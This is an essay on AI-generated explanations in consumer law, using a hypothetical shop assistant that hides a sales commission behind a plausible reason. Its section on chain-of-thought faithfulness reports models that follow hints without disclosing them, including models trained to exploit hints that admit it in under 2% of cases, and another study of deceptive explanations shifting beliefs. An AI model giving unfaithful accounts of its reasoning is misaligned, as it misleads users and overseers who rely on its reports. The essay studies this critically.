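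The commentary also suggests a way to find the principal reasons. For each factor, the lender compares the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose people who barely pass average 30 points for income, 20 for length of residence and 15 for credit history, and the applicant scored 28, 8 and 14. She fell 12 points short on residence and at most two on anything else, so residence is the main reason. The comparison is simple when a system adds up points, but much harder when a neural network combines hundreds of factors and the effect of each depends on the others.

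Some lenders decide in two stages, and under the commentary they must take their reasons from the stage the applicant failed. If she passes the automatic scoring and a loan officer then rejects her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. The kettle shop also works in two stages. One program ranks the kettles, and a language model writes the reply. Under an equivalent rule, the shop would have to take its reason from the ranking program, where it added the commission. A reason the language model composed from the product page would not comply.

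The CFPB used to apply these rules to AI explicitly. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by pointing to the complexity of their algorithm. It also warned that methods for explaining a decision afterwards only approximate the model, so lenders had to be able to check the approximation. A 2023 circular, reproduced by the industry service Compliance Alliance, stated that vague or overly broad reasons do not comply either. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records. A 2024 circular about comparison websites that steer people towards financial products for the operator's benefit was closer to the kettle case than the other two, and the CFPB withdrew it on the same day.

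The withdrawals left the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary in place, so a lender must still give accurate reasons whatever software it uses. But the duty applies only when a lender refuses credit or takes a similar step against the applicant. If a lender's assistant recommends the more expensive of two loans because that loan earns the lender more, Regulation B does not require the lender to give a reason for the recommendation.

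### European duties to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. She asked how the firm had reached that result. The case, C-203/22, went to the Court of Justice of the EU, which ruled in February 2025 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to an explanation. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. If the firm considers part of the answer a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

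The Court suggested that a firm might tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is useful, but the firm chooses what to vary. A shop could truthfully tell the kettle shopper, "If you hadn't asked for a temperature dial, we would have recommended the $55 model," and still hide the commission. This GDPR right also covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it would not cover a kettle recommendation. The right may change, since the European Parliament was still considering a bill to amend the GDPR as of August 2026 (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

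Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. A person who believes the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but systems that recommend household goods do not.

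It is not entirely clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules on such high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the delay covers three sections of the Act's third chapter, while the Act as a whole began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, so the right appears to be in force. But the postponed sections include the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, and a lender could argue that the right has no effect until those rules apply.

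Other EU laws require online businesses to disclose how they rank things. A 2019 regulation requires online marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters behind their rankings and whether payment can influence those rankings. Since 2022, websites that let consumers search the goods of several sellers have had to show similar information close to the results. The Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. These laws would apply to the kettle shop only if it also listed other sellers' goods.

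They also require a description of the system in general, not of a particular result. "We rank products by relevance, customer ratings, price and commission" could satisfy them without telling the shopper whether commission affected the ranking of her kettle. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) calls such a description a global explanation and an account of one decision a local explanation. Regulation B requires local explanations, which tell a person more but are harder to get right.

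In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the European Commission to go further by issuing guidelines under which companies would explain serious decisions without waiting for a request, and would have to justify any refusal to explain. BEUC argues that an explanation must contain enough for a person to recognise a breach of her rights and complain about it. It fears that Article 86 could otherwise become a formality.

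Chung and colleagues similarly warn that the rules will become a box-ticking exercise unless governments state clearly what they require and allow for the limits of current methods, which often produce misleading or incomplete explanations. If the law requires explanations that these methods can't reliably supply, companies will buy software that generates something acceptable, and people will trust it more than they should. They make a partial exception for the American credit rule, which covers one narrow activity and in effect forbids lenders to use a system whose main factors they cannot isolate.

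### An economic argument against full explanations

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, object to explanation mandates for a different reason. Their model, which the journal Marketing Science later published, has two competing firms that sell a product based on AI, such as a loan. Each firm decides whether to offer explanations, then the quality of its product, then its price. A customer's benefit from buying is

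u = V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|

V is what any such product is worth to her, q is the quality of this one, θ is how much she cares about quality, and p is the price. The last term is what she loses when the explanation doesn't suit her. The level of explanation, ξ, runs from 0 for none to 1 for a complete one. In the loan example, it is roughly the share of the relevant factors that the lender explains. Firms can explain in different ways, and |x − e| is the distance between a firm's way of explaining and the one that would suit this customer best. Finally, t is how much that distance bothers people.

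A complete explanation suits everybody, because at ξ = 1 the last term disappears. But this also removes a difference between the firms. Suppose t is $10 and the firms explain in opposite ways, so the distance between them is 1. If both explain at a level of 0.2, a customer who likes the first firm's way best will pay it up to $8 more than its rival for equal quality. At a level of 0.9, she will pay only $1 more. Neither firm can then charge much more than the other without losing its customers.

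If the law sets the same explanation level ξ for both firms and they compete mainly on explanations, each firm's profit in the model is t(1 − ξ)/2 − 1/(144β), where β measures how expensive quality is. The first term is the firm's income from half the customers, and the second is its spending on quality. At full explanation (ξ = 1), the firms earn no income but still spend on quality, so both leave the market and the customers the law was meant to help have nothing to buy.

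The finding is narrower than the title suggests. In the model, mandatory explanations generally leave society at least as well off as optional ones. Requiring complete explanations does harm under certain market conditions, and a regulator could avoid that harm by requiring partial ones. The model assumes that explanations cost firms nothing, that explaining more doesn't make the AI less accurate, and that every customer buys exactly one product. The first assumption, if anything, makes a mandate look better than it would be in practice.

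For the kettle, the most important assumption is that customers can already see each product's quality and price. They like explanations but don't need them to choose well. Firms in the model also can't give false explanations, because ξ measures only how much information an explanation contains. The model is therefore evidence about a duty to explain everything, but not against a rule that lets firms explain as little as they like as long as what they say is accurate, because firms under that rule could still differ in how much they explain.

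### Faithful and plausible explanations

Either kind of duty does little if nobody can detect false reasons. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces the reader, without being faithful to what produced the recommendation. "It has a temperature dial, which suits green tea" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation of why the $90 kettle came first. "Campaign 7 added 0.31 to this item's score" might be faithful but mean nothing to the shopper. Careful reading is therefore a poor way to check whether an explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this point about medical AI, where a model can give a correct answer and complete reasoning that did not cause it.

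An explanation produced after a decision can easily miss the cause. In the kettle shop, the language model receives the shopper's request, the product pages and the name of the winning kettle. This input doesn't include the commission, so the model cannot mention it. The model writes the best reason the available material supports, which can mislead the shopper even if nobody instructed it to.

Having one model both choose a product and explain the choice doesn't solve the problem. A language model produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by continuing in a way its training made likely. Its training data contain plenty of reasons why people like particular kettles, but no record of the calculations that led the model to choose this one. Separate explanation software usually describes a complex system with a simpler approximation, which can leave out whatever mattered in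 a particular case. Chung and colleagues observe that a complete explanation could replace the system it explains.

Reasoning models seem more promising because they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so the steps can influence the answer. But the steps can also omit things. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research in which models settled on an answer early and kept producing reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint about the answer creates a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, none of which mentions the hint. Similarly, a model given information about a commission might describe the sponsored kettle a little more favorably at each step.

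### Tests of whether models mention what changed their answers

Researchers can't look up the true cause of a model's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as having "no directly observable gold standard". But researchers can introduce a cause themselves. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a cue that favours a particular answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer. Since only the cue changed, an explanation that doesn't mention it is probably incomplete.

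*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives an example of the set-up. The researchers took 100 anecdotes in which, by strong consensus of an online community, the writer had behaved badly. They asked a small model whether the writer was in the wrong, then asked again after adding that an expert thought the writer was not.

Turpin and colleagues established this method in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models they tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, became more likely to answer "(A)" on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations supporting biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

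Those models did not produce the long reasoning of later systems. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers repeated the exercise with two that did, using six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was on average longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not necessarily an honest one. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models during training for choosing the wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases. This is troubling for commerce, because a shop that trains its assistant to maximise revenue also rewards the outcome and not an honest account of how the assistant achieved it.

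Both models are now several generations old, and later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models mentioned it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How a developer trained a model mattered more than its size. The models failed to mention hints that flattered the user's opinion almost half the time.

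Young also compared the models' reasoning with the answers they showed the user. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the gap may also arise because answers are much shorter than reasoning and leave out most of it. The effect on a shopper is the same either way, because she sees only the answer. But an investigator who reads a company's stored reasoning may find mention of a commission that the reply left out.

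*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a set of 5,100 samples that is the most relevant recent test for shopping assistants. Earlier tests put the preference cue in the user's message. FACE-Eval also includes cues in databases and retrieved documents, where a shop's assistant is more likely to pick up a preference. Every model disclosed following these cues less often than it disclosed following cues from the user. Models also disclosed less often when they had to infer a preference from raw material than when it was stated outright. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning did not reliably increase disclosure.

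*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes these tests, arguing that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The tests can also err the other way, because a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no effect. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that on hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The figure for any one model is therefore rough. Still, the tests show that a model can be influenced by something and give a fluent explanation that leaves it out, so a company can't treat its assistant's account of itself as evidence.

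A company can also adjust an explanation method so that it looks honest under inspection, which is another reason to test the system's behaviour instead of its explanations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this idea to ordinary chatbot conversations. It takes a claim about why a model did something, changes the supposed cause, and reruns the model to see whether it behaves differently, without requiring a theory of what happens inside the model. In one evaluation, tools that examine a model's internal workings were no more useful for judging such claims than the transcript alone.

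### Auditing the kettle assistant

A court needs to know only whether the commission changed the recommendation, not everything that went on in the shop's system. The shop can test this by setting the commission to zero and running the same requests again.

Suppose an investigator draws 200 kettle requests at random from the shop's records and reruns them on a saved copy of the system with the original prices, stock and customer data. A system that includes a language model may give different answers to the same request, so she first runs them all twice with the commission in place to measure how much the results vary by chance. She then runs them a third time without the commission, changing nothing else. The results below are invented.

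| Run | Requests in which the top pick differs from run 1 | Requests in which the $90 kettle comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Commission included | – | 110 |
| 2. Commission included, repeated | 6 | 110 |
| 3. Commission set to zero | 64 | 50 |

Chance alone changes the top pick in 3% of requests, and removing the commission changes it in 32%. With a sample of 200, the true figure for all the shop's kettle requests is probably between 26% and 38%. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference.

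In the first run, the assistant recommended the $90 kettle to 110 shoppers "because it best fits what you asked for". In the third run, that kettle lost first place in 62 of those 110 cases and gained it in two others. So for 56% of the shoppers who read the disputed sentence, the kettle would not have come first without the commission, and the word "because" was false or badly incomplete. It may well have been true for the other 48.

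The audit does not yet show whether the kettle fits best. If the shop's ordinary ranking measures popularity, removing the commission only reveals the most popular kettle. The investigator therefore takes the 62 changed cases and compares both kettles with what each shopper asked for, such as a capacity of 1.5 litres or a boiling time under four minutes. Suppose the kettle displaced by the commission met more of the requirements than the sponsored one in 40 cases, the same number in 15 and fewer in seven. "Best fits" was then false in 40 cases. In the 15 ties, "best" was at most an exaggeration. In the remaining seven, the sponsored kettle was the better match, but the shop put it first because of the commission.

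The investigator can also test the sentence separately from the ranking. She gives the language model the kettle that came tenth, tells it that this is the recommendation, and asks it to write the reply. If the model still writes "because it best fits what you asked for" nearly every time, the sentence does not depend on fit, and the system attaches it to whatever the ranking program supplies.

An audit like this works best when the commission is a number in a formula. If the ranking program was trained on sales that earlier promotions had influenced, setting today's commission to zero would not remove that influence, and the audit would understate the commission's effect. If the shop had trained a single model to increase revenue, there might be no commission figure to change. The investigator would then need to compare the model with a version trained on something else, such as customers'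 later ratings, and the two sides would argue about whether the comparison was fair.

The other difficulty is access, since an outsider can send the assistant requests but can't switch off the commission. She might compare its recommendations before and after a sponsor's contract ends, though prices and stock may change at the same time. The FTC can demand records and testimony during an investigation, and a private plaintiff in a state court can seek them once her case survives an early motion to dismiss. But neither can rerun a system that the shop has since overwritten, so a duty to give true reasons would also need a duty to keep records.

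### Putting the burden on the firm

In an ordinary false-claim case, uncertainty helps the company. If nobody can say why a shop's system recommended a kettle, the FTC may be unable to prove that the stated reason was wrong. The substantiation rule reverses this because it requires the shop to have grounds for its claim before making it. A shop that doesn't know why its system recommended a product has no basis for giving a reason, so the lack of any gold standard for faithfulness counts against the shop.

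This would be a new use of the rule. The rule requires a reasonable basis, not certainty, so a company could comply without tracing every influence on a large language model's output, which no firm can do. The FTC also takes the cost of checking into account. The kettle audit requires 600 automated requests and somebody to read the results, which costs little for a claim that the shop repeats to thousands of customers. The shop would have to run the audit before it used the sentence.

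The shop would also have to decide what result is good enough. If the commission changed one recommendation in 500, few people would call the explanation deceptive. If it changed 56% of them, the shop would have no serious defence. Between those figures, the answer would depend largely on the product, since an error rate that is tolerable for kettles could cost mortgage borrowers a lot of money. A copy test might also matter, because shoppers could take "because" to mean that fit was the only consideration or just the main one.

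A company can avoid most of this trouble by running its ranking twice for every request, once with the commission and once without. If the same kettle comes first both times, and the ranking without commission measures fit, the assistant can print "because it best fits what you asked for". In the invented audit, it could have done so for 48 of the 110 shoppers. For the other 62, it could have recommended the kettle that ranked first on fit, or recommended the sponsored one and disclosed the commission.

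It could also recommend the sponsored kettle and give no reason, or mention only the kettle's temperature dial. A substantiation rule does not prevent this, because it governs the claims a seller makes and cannot force the seller to make any. Only a duty to give reasons, like the one in Regulation B, would do that. Such a duty is easier to justify for loans, insurance and other choices where a hidden payment can cost someone thousands of dollars. Lenders already have to keep track of their reasons for refusing credit, so requiring them to do the same for the products they recommend would be a smaller step than requiring every shop to explain its recommendations.

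## How far explanations change what people decide

A misleading claim breaks the law only if it is likely to affect what people choose or do. So even if an audit shows that the kettle shop's stated reason was false for more than half of the shoppers who read it, the shop would have a good defence if nobody acts on such reasons. It could argue that the shopper saw a $90 kettle at the top of the screen, liked it and would have bought it without being given a reason. Researchers have tested many times whether explanations change decisions, by giving people the same AI advice with and without an explanation.

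### How researchers measure reliance

Reliance means following a system's advice, and overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Researchers measure how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. The difference between the two rates indicates whether people can tell good advice from bad.

Suppose an assistant names the better of two kettles in 80 of 100 cases. A shopper who accepts 90% of its recommendations, whether they are good or bad, takes 72 good ones and 18 bad ones. She rejects the other two bad ones, so she makes 74 correct choices. If explanations persuade her to accept everything, she makes 80 correct choices. Her results improve even though she is no better at spotting bad recommendations and now accepts all 20 of them.

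In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who made decisions with AI advice. Sixteen reported accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the system, but Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether people followed the advice for good reason. In 20 of the studies, participants made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This design lets researchers focus on cases where the person and the system initially disagreed.

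People can make the same mistake as an AI system without being influenced by it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best*, asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised pupils effectively. People who had no AI advice gave the wrong answer slightly more than half the time on the items that the AI got wrong. Wrong advice raised that rate, but the AI can't be blamed for all of the errors.

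Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action, so a shopper may distrust an assistant and still follow its advice because she is in a hurry. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that chatbots make overreliance harder to measure, since their answers can be partly correct or concern matters of taste. Most experiments therefore use questions with known answers, unlike a shopper's request for a kettle that will look nice in her kitchen.

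### False explanations of news headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of false reasons in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 Americans to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, the participant saw an AI system's verdict on the headline and could revise the rating. About half saw only the verdict, such as "This is TRUE", while the others also saw a reason for it. Everyone saw both correct and wrong verdicts.

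The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports the wrong verdict, regardless of anyone's intentions. For example, one false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation hadn't said anything about such an event. The deceptive explanation was that the headline was true, and it described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

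The language model GPT-3 wrote all the explanations. The researchers ranked them automatically, checked the best ones for truth and logic, and kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The table gives the estimated effect of wrong verdicts on people's ratings, on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
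| Further effect of adding a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdicts had the larger effect, but the explanations added to it in both cases. The reasons a shop's assistant gives could therefore still be harmful, even if its ranking accounts for most of the effect on customers.

Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news often is. Another possibility is that honest explanations had less room to change ratings, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that falsehood itself is persuasive, but it shows that a false explanation need not be less persuasive than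 an honest one.

Whether an explanation was logically valid made some difference to what people believed. The researchers called an explanation valid if its verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was true. "This is the best kettle for green tea because it has a steel finish" is invalid, since a kettle could have a steel finish and not be the best. For false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones. For true headlines, the difference was similar in size but not statistically significant. Some readers apparently notice when a reason doesn't support its conclusion, but they can't notice a false premise in the same way. "It came first because it fits your needs best" is logical if the reader accepts what it says about the ranking.

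Careful thinking did not appear to protect people from deceptive explanations. Participants' scores on a short cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles whose first, intuitive answer is wrong, were not significantly related to how far the explanations moved them. People who said they knew more about a headline's subject were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. When people saw a wrong verdict without an explanation, those who trusted AI more followed it further. But the additional effect of an explanation did not depend significantly on trust, so scepticism about AI seems to have offered little protection against the explanation itself.

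The earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covered about 1,200 people because it also included 610 who rated trivia statements. Its main estimates are the same news headline estimates as in the later version, so it does not independently confirm them.

The experiment used GPT-3, which is now many generations old. Newer models write more fluently and can tailor a reason to the reader, which might make their false explanations more persuasive, but this experiment does not show by how much. It also measured beliefs just after people read the explanation, and nobody had to spend money based on those beliefs.

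### Better results without better judgement

In an experiment more like shopping, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people advertisements from a German used-car website and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs alone, its written specifications alone, and both together. Three car experts supplied the correct answers. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time.

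Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw the separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications, or a written explanation, or both. Participants who saw everything made the right decision in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. A company could present this difference as proof that explanations help people decide well.

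The next table divides the results according to whether the AI was right. Each figure is a number of decisions per 100.

| | Overall advice only | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person followed it | 50.8 | 58.0 |
| AI right, person overrode it | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| AI wrong, person followed it | 14.1 | 16.1 |
| AI wrong, person overrode it | 10.9 | 8.9 |

With the richest display, people made about seven more correct decisions because they followed more good advice, but lost two because they also followed more bad advice. When the AI was right, the share of cases in which people followed it rose from 67.8% to 77.4%. When it was wrong, the share in which they overrode it fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

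People who saw the richest display followed 9.6 percentage points more of the AI's good advice than people who saw only the overall advice, but they also followed 8.4 points more of its bad advice. The display therefore barely improved their judgement. They were 12.8 points more likely to follow the AI when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 11.6 points for people who saw only the overall advice. Someone who ignored the cars and copied the AI every time would have been right in 75% of cases, more often than either group.

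The benefit therefore depended on how often the AI was right. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right only 25% of the time, the richest display would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46%. The two displays would have led to equal accuracy with an AI that was right about 47% of the time. This matters for steered systems because a commission can make the advice worse while the explanations stay just as persuasive.

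The increase in following good advice was clear, but the fall in overriding bad advice was not statistically significant across the four groups, partly because only a quarter of the cases involved bad advice. The pattern was clearer when the researchers analysed the two features separately. Showing the photograph and specification assessments led people to follow good advice more often and significantly reduced how often they overrode bad advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. Written explanations also led people to follow good advice more often, but their effect on overriding bad advice was too small to distinguish from chance, so they did not make people detectably better or worse at catching errors.

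Mishra and colleagues traced most of the change to cases where the two separate assessments agreed. In those cases, people overrode bad advice 25% of the time when shown the assessments, down from 37.5% without them. When the assessments disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The AI was right equally often whether or not they agreed, so agreement was not a sign that the advice was good. Both assessments came from the same model, which could easily have made the same mistake twice. A shop that displayed "matches your needs" and "matches expert opinion" beside a kettle might persuade people in this way even if one program had produced both lines.

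### Explanations that make checking easier

Researchers disagreed about how far explanations change people's decisions before chatbots became common. Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions, where checking an explanation could take nearly as much effort as doing the task.

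Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right, so an explanation should reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier. They tested this with mazes. A person solving a large maze may accept the AI's answer without checking it, but if the AI highlights its proposed route, she can quickly see whether it passes through a wall. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced it.

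The two results are compatible, because a highlighted route lets someone test an answer, while a paragraph of argument may only give them more to believe. Some recent work supports this distinction. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that in a question-answering task, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. In the study of tutors' praise, Chen and colleagues compared written reasons with highlighting of the relevant words. Only the written reasons increased overreliance, and neither made people significantly more accurate. Both made people slower, so the written reasons did not increase overreliance merely by letting people skip the task.

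Explanations that argue both for and against an AI's answer may also help people judge whether it is correct. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. People accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, about 58% when the explanation argued only for the AI's answer, and about 47% when it argued both for and against it. They also accepted more of the correct answers with the two-sided explanation than with none.

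With only 25 people in each group, these differences are uncertain. The researchers' measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, also complicates their conclusion that one-sided explanations mislead people. It was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. One-sided explanations lowered it to 43.9% because people accepted many more correct answers as well as more wrong ones.

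*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a general rule that explanations cause overreliance. In the study, 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click on the same screen. People used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and explanations did not significantly change either rate.

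Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. Participants given written explanations opened fewer documents, which suggests that the explanations replaced some checking, but they still opened enough to avoid being misled more often. The task encouraged checking, since the researchers asked people to evaluate the AI and offered "do more research" as one of the two choices. A shop is more likely to prompt customers to buy than to do more research.

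A shop could still make part of its explanation easy to check, for example by putting the manufacturer's figures next to the claim "boils in under four minutes". Doing the same for "ranked first because it best fits what you asked for" would be harder, because no product page shows how the products would rank without the commission.

### Sources, contradictions and length

With most chatbots, users have to go further to check the evidence. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this arrangement with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta was right, whether it gave an explanation and whether it listed sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

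| What accompanied Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed more often if it was wrong, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. An explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were more useful, since they increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

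Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who clicked were better at rejecting wrong answers, but many of the others treated the presence of links as a sign of quality. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but links chosen by a seller or invented by a model could make a bad recommendation look well supported.

Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with these three explanations less often than with the other wrong ones, but still about 70% of the time.

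In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. A company that lengthened its assistant's explanations because customers preferred longer ones could therefore make the assistant more persuasive without adding any false statement.

The effect of a system's stated confidence is less consistent. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that confidence was not a strong predictor of whether people switched answers. But in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, people used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when it displayed high certainty and 47% when it displayed low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants were therefore influenced by a number unrelated to whether the verdict was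 right, which is a reason to take a display such as "94% match" seriously as a claim.

A general explanation of how the technology works may have little influence. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested one on people looking for health information. The explanation did not significantly change their trust in language models or their confidence about when to rely on them. In the other studies, the explanations that changed behaviour were about the specific answer the reader was given.

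### When reliance supports materiality

These experiments weaken the shop's claim that nobody acts on an assistant's reasons. In several tasks, people were more likely to follow advice when it came with a reason than when the same advice came without one. The FTC presumes that an express claim like "it best fits what you asked for" is material, so the evidence would be most useful if the shop tried to rebut that presumption or if the claim was only implied.

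Still, a study of exam questions is only indirect evidence about how people choose kettles, and the fact-checking study shows that an explanation can have no measurable effect on reliance. Results from the shop's own customers would be much better evidence. They may already exist, because online shops routinely test different wordings on randomly chosen groups of visitors.

The shop's choice of wordings to compare matters. Suppose it shows the sponsored kettle in first place to three groups of 3,000 shoppers and changes only the sentence underneath for each group. The results here are invented.

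| Sentence under the kettle | Shoppers who buy it |
|---|---|
| No reason | 24% |
| "Ranked first because it best fits what you asked for" | 33% |
| "Ranked third for fit, and moved to first because we earn a commission on it" | 25% |

The first two rows show that the disputed sentence raised sales by nine percentage points. That is useful evidence, but an accurate and appealing reason might have raised them too. The second and third rows bear more directly on materiality because they compare sales under the false reason with sales when shoppers learned the truth about the ranking. About 8% of shoppers bought the kettle with the false reason but would not have bought it with the true one.

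If the third group had also bought the kettle 33% of the time, the shop could argue that its customers did not care about the commission. The FTC might answer that the customers hadn't noticed the disclosure, and both sides would then need evidence about what shoppers read and understood. Experiments with sponsored chatbot recommendations address that problem separately.

An explanation can be material even if it improves people's decisions on average, as the richest display did in the used-car experiment. The FTC counts a choice changed by a false claim as an injury in itself, so the shop could not defend a false explanation by showing that most people who believed it were satisfied with the kettles they bought.

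The law also covers conduct other than buying. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 65% of people who saw a wrong answer without an explanation said they were likely to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those who saw a wrong answer with one. Those who saw an explanation also felt more confident in their final answers. A shopper who would otherwise have asked whether a cheaper product does the same thing may stop at the first plausible reason. An explanation that discourages her from comparing products has affected her conduct, even if she would have bought the same kettle anyway.

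### Why a change in behaviour does not prove deception

Materiality is only one element of deception. The FTC would also have to show that an explanation was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and accurate explanations change behaviour too. In the same experiment, explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%. If a shop's assistant truthfully explained that a kettle boils quickly, the shop might sell more kettles without deceiving anyone.

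Overreliance doesn't prove this either. Someone can follow bad advice because the system made an accidental error, because she was in a hurry, or because she would have made the same mistake alone. Sayyed objected to the FTC's draft on the ground that relying on something doesn't show that a person believes it.

The headline study measured beliefs, so it provides a different kind of evidence. Its participants became more convinced of specific falsehoods after reading explanations that supported those falsehoods, which is close to what the law means by misleading. A copy test of the kettle reply could similarly measure beliefs about the ranking, which a sales figure cannot do.

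The used-car experiment is a harder case. The display accurately showed that two assessments agreed, but their agreement made people less likely to reject bad advice. The display could have left a false net impression if a significant minority of reasonable buyers took the assessments for independent opinions. But if buyers understood that one model had produced both and followed the advice anyway, deception law would have no false belief to correct. Mishra and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for their result, that participants mistook the agreement for confirmation, but they did not establish what participants believed.

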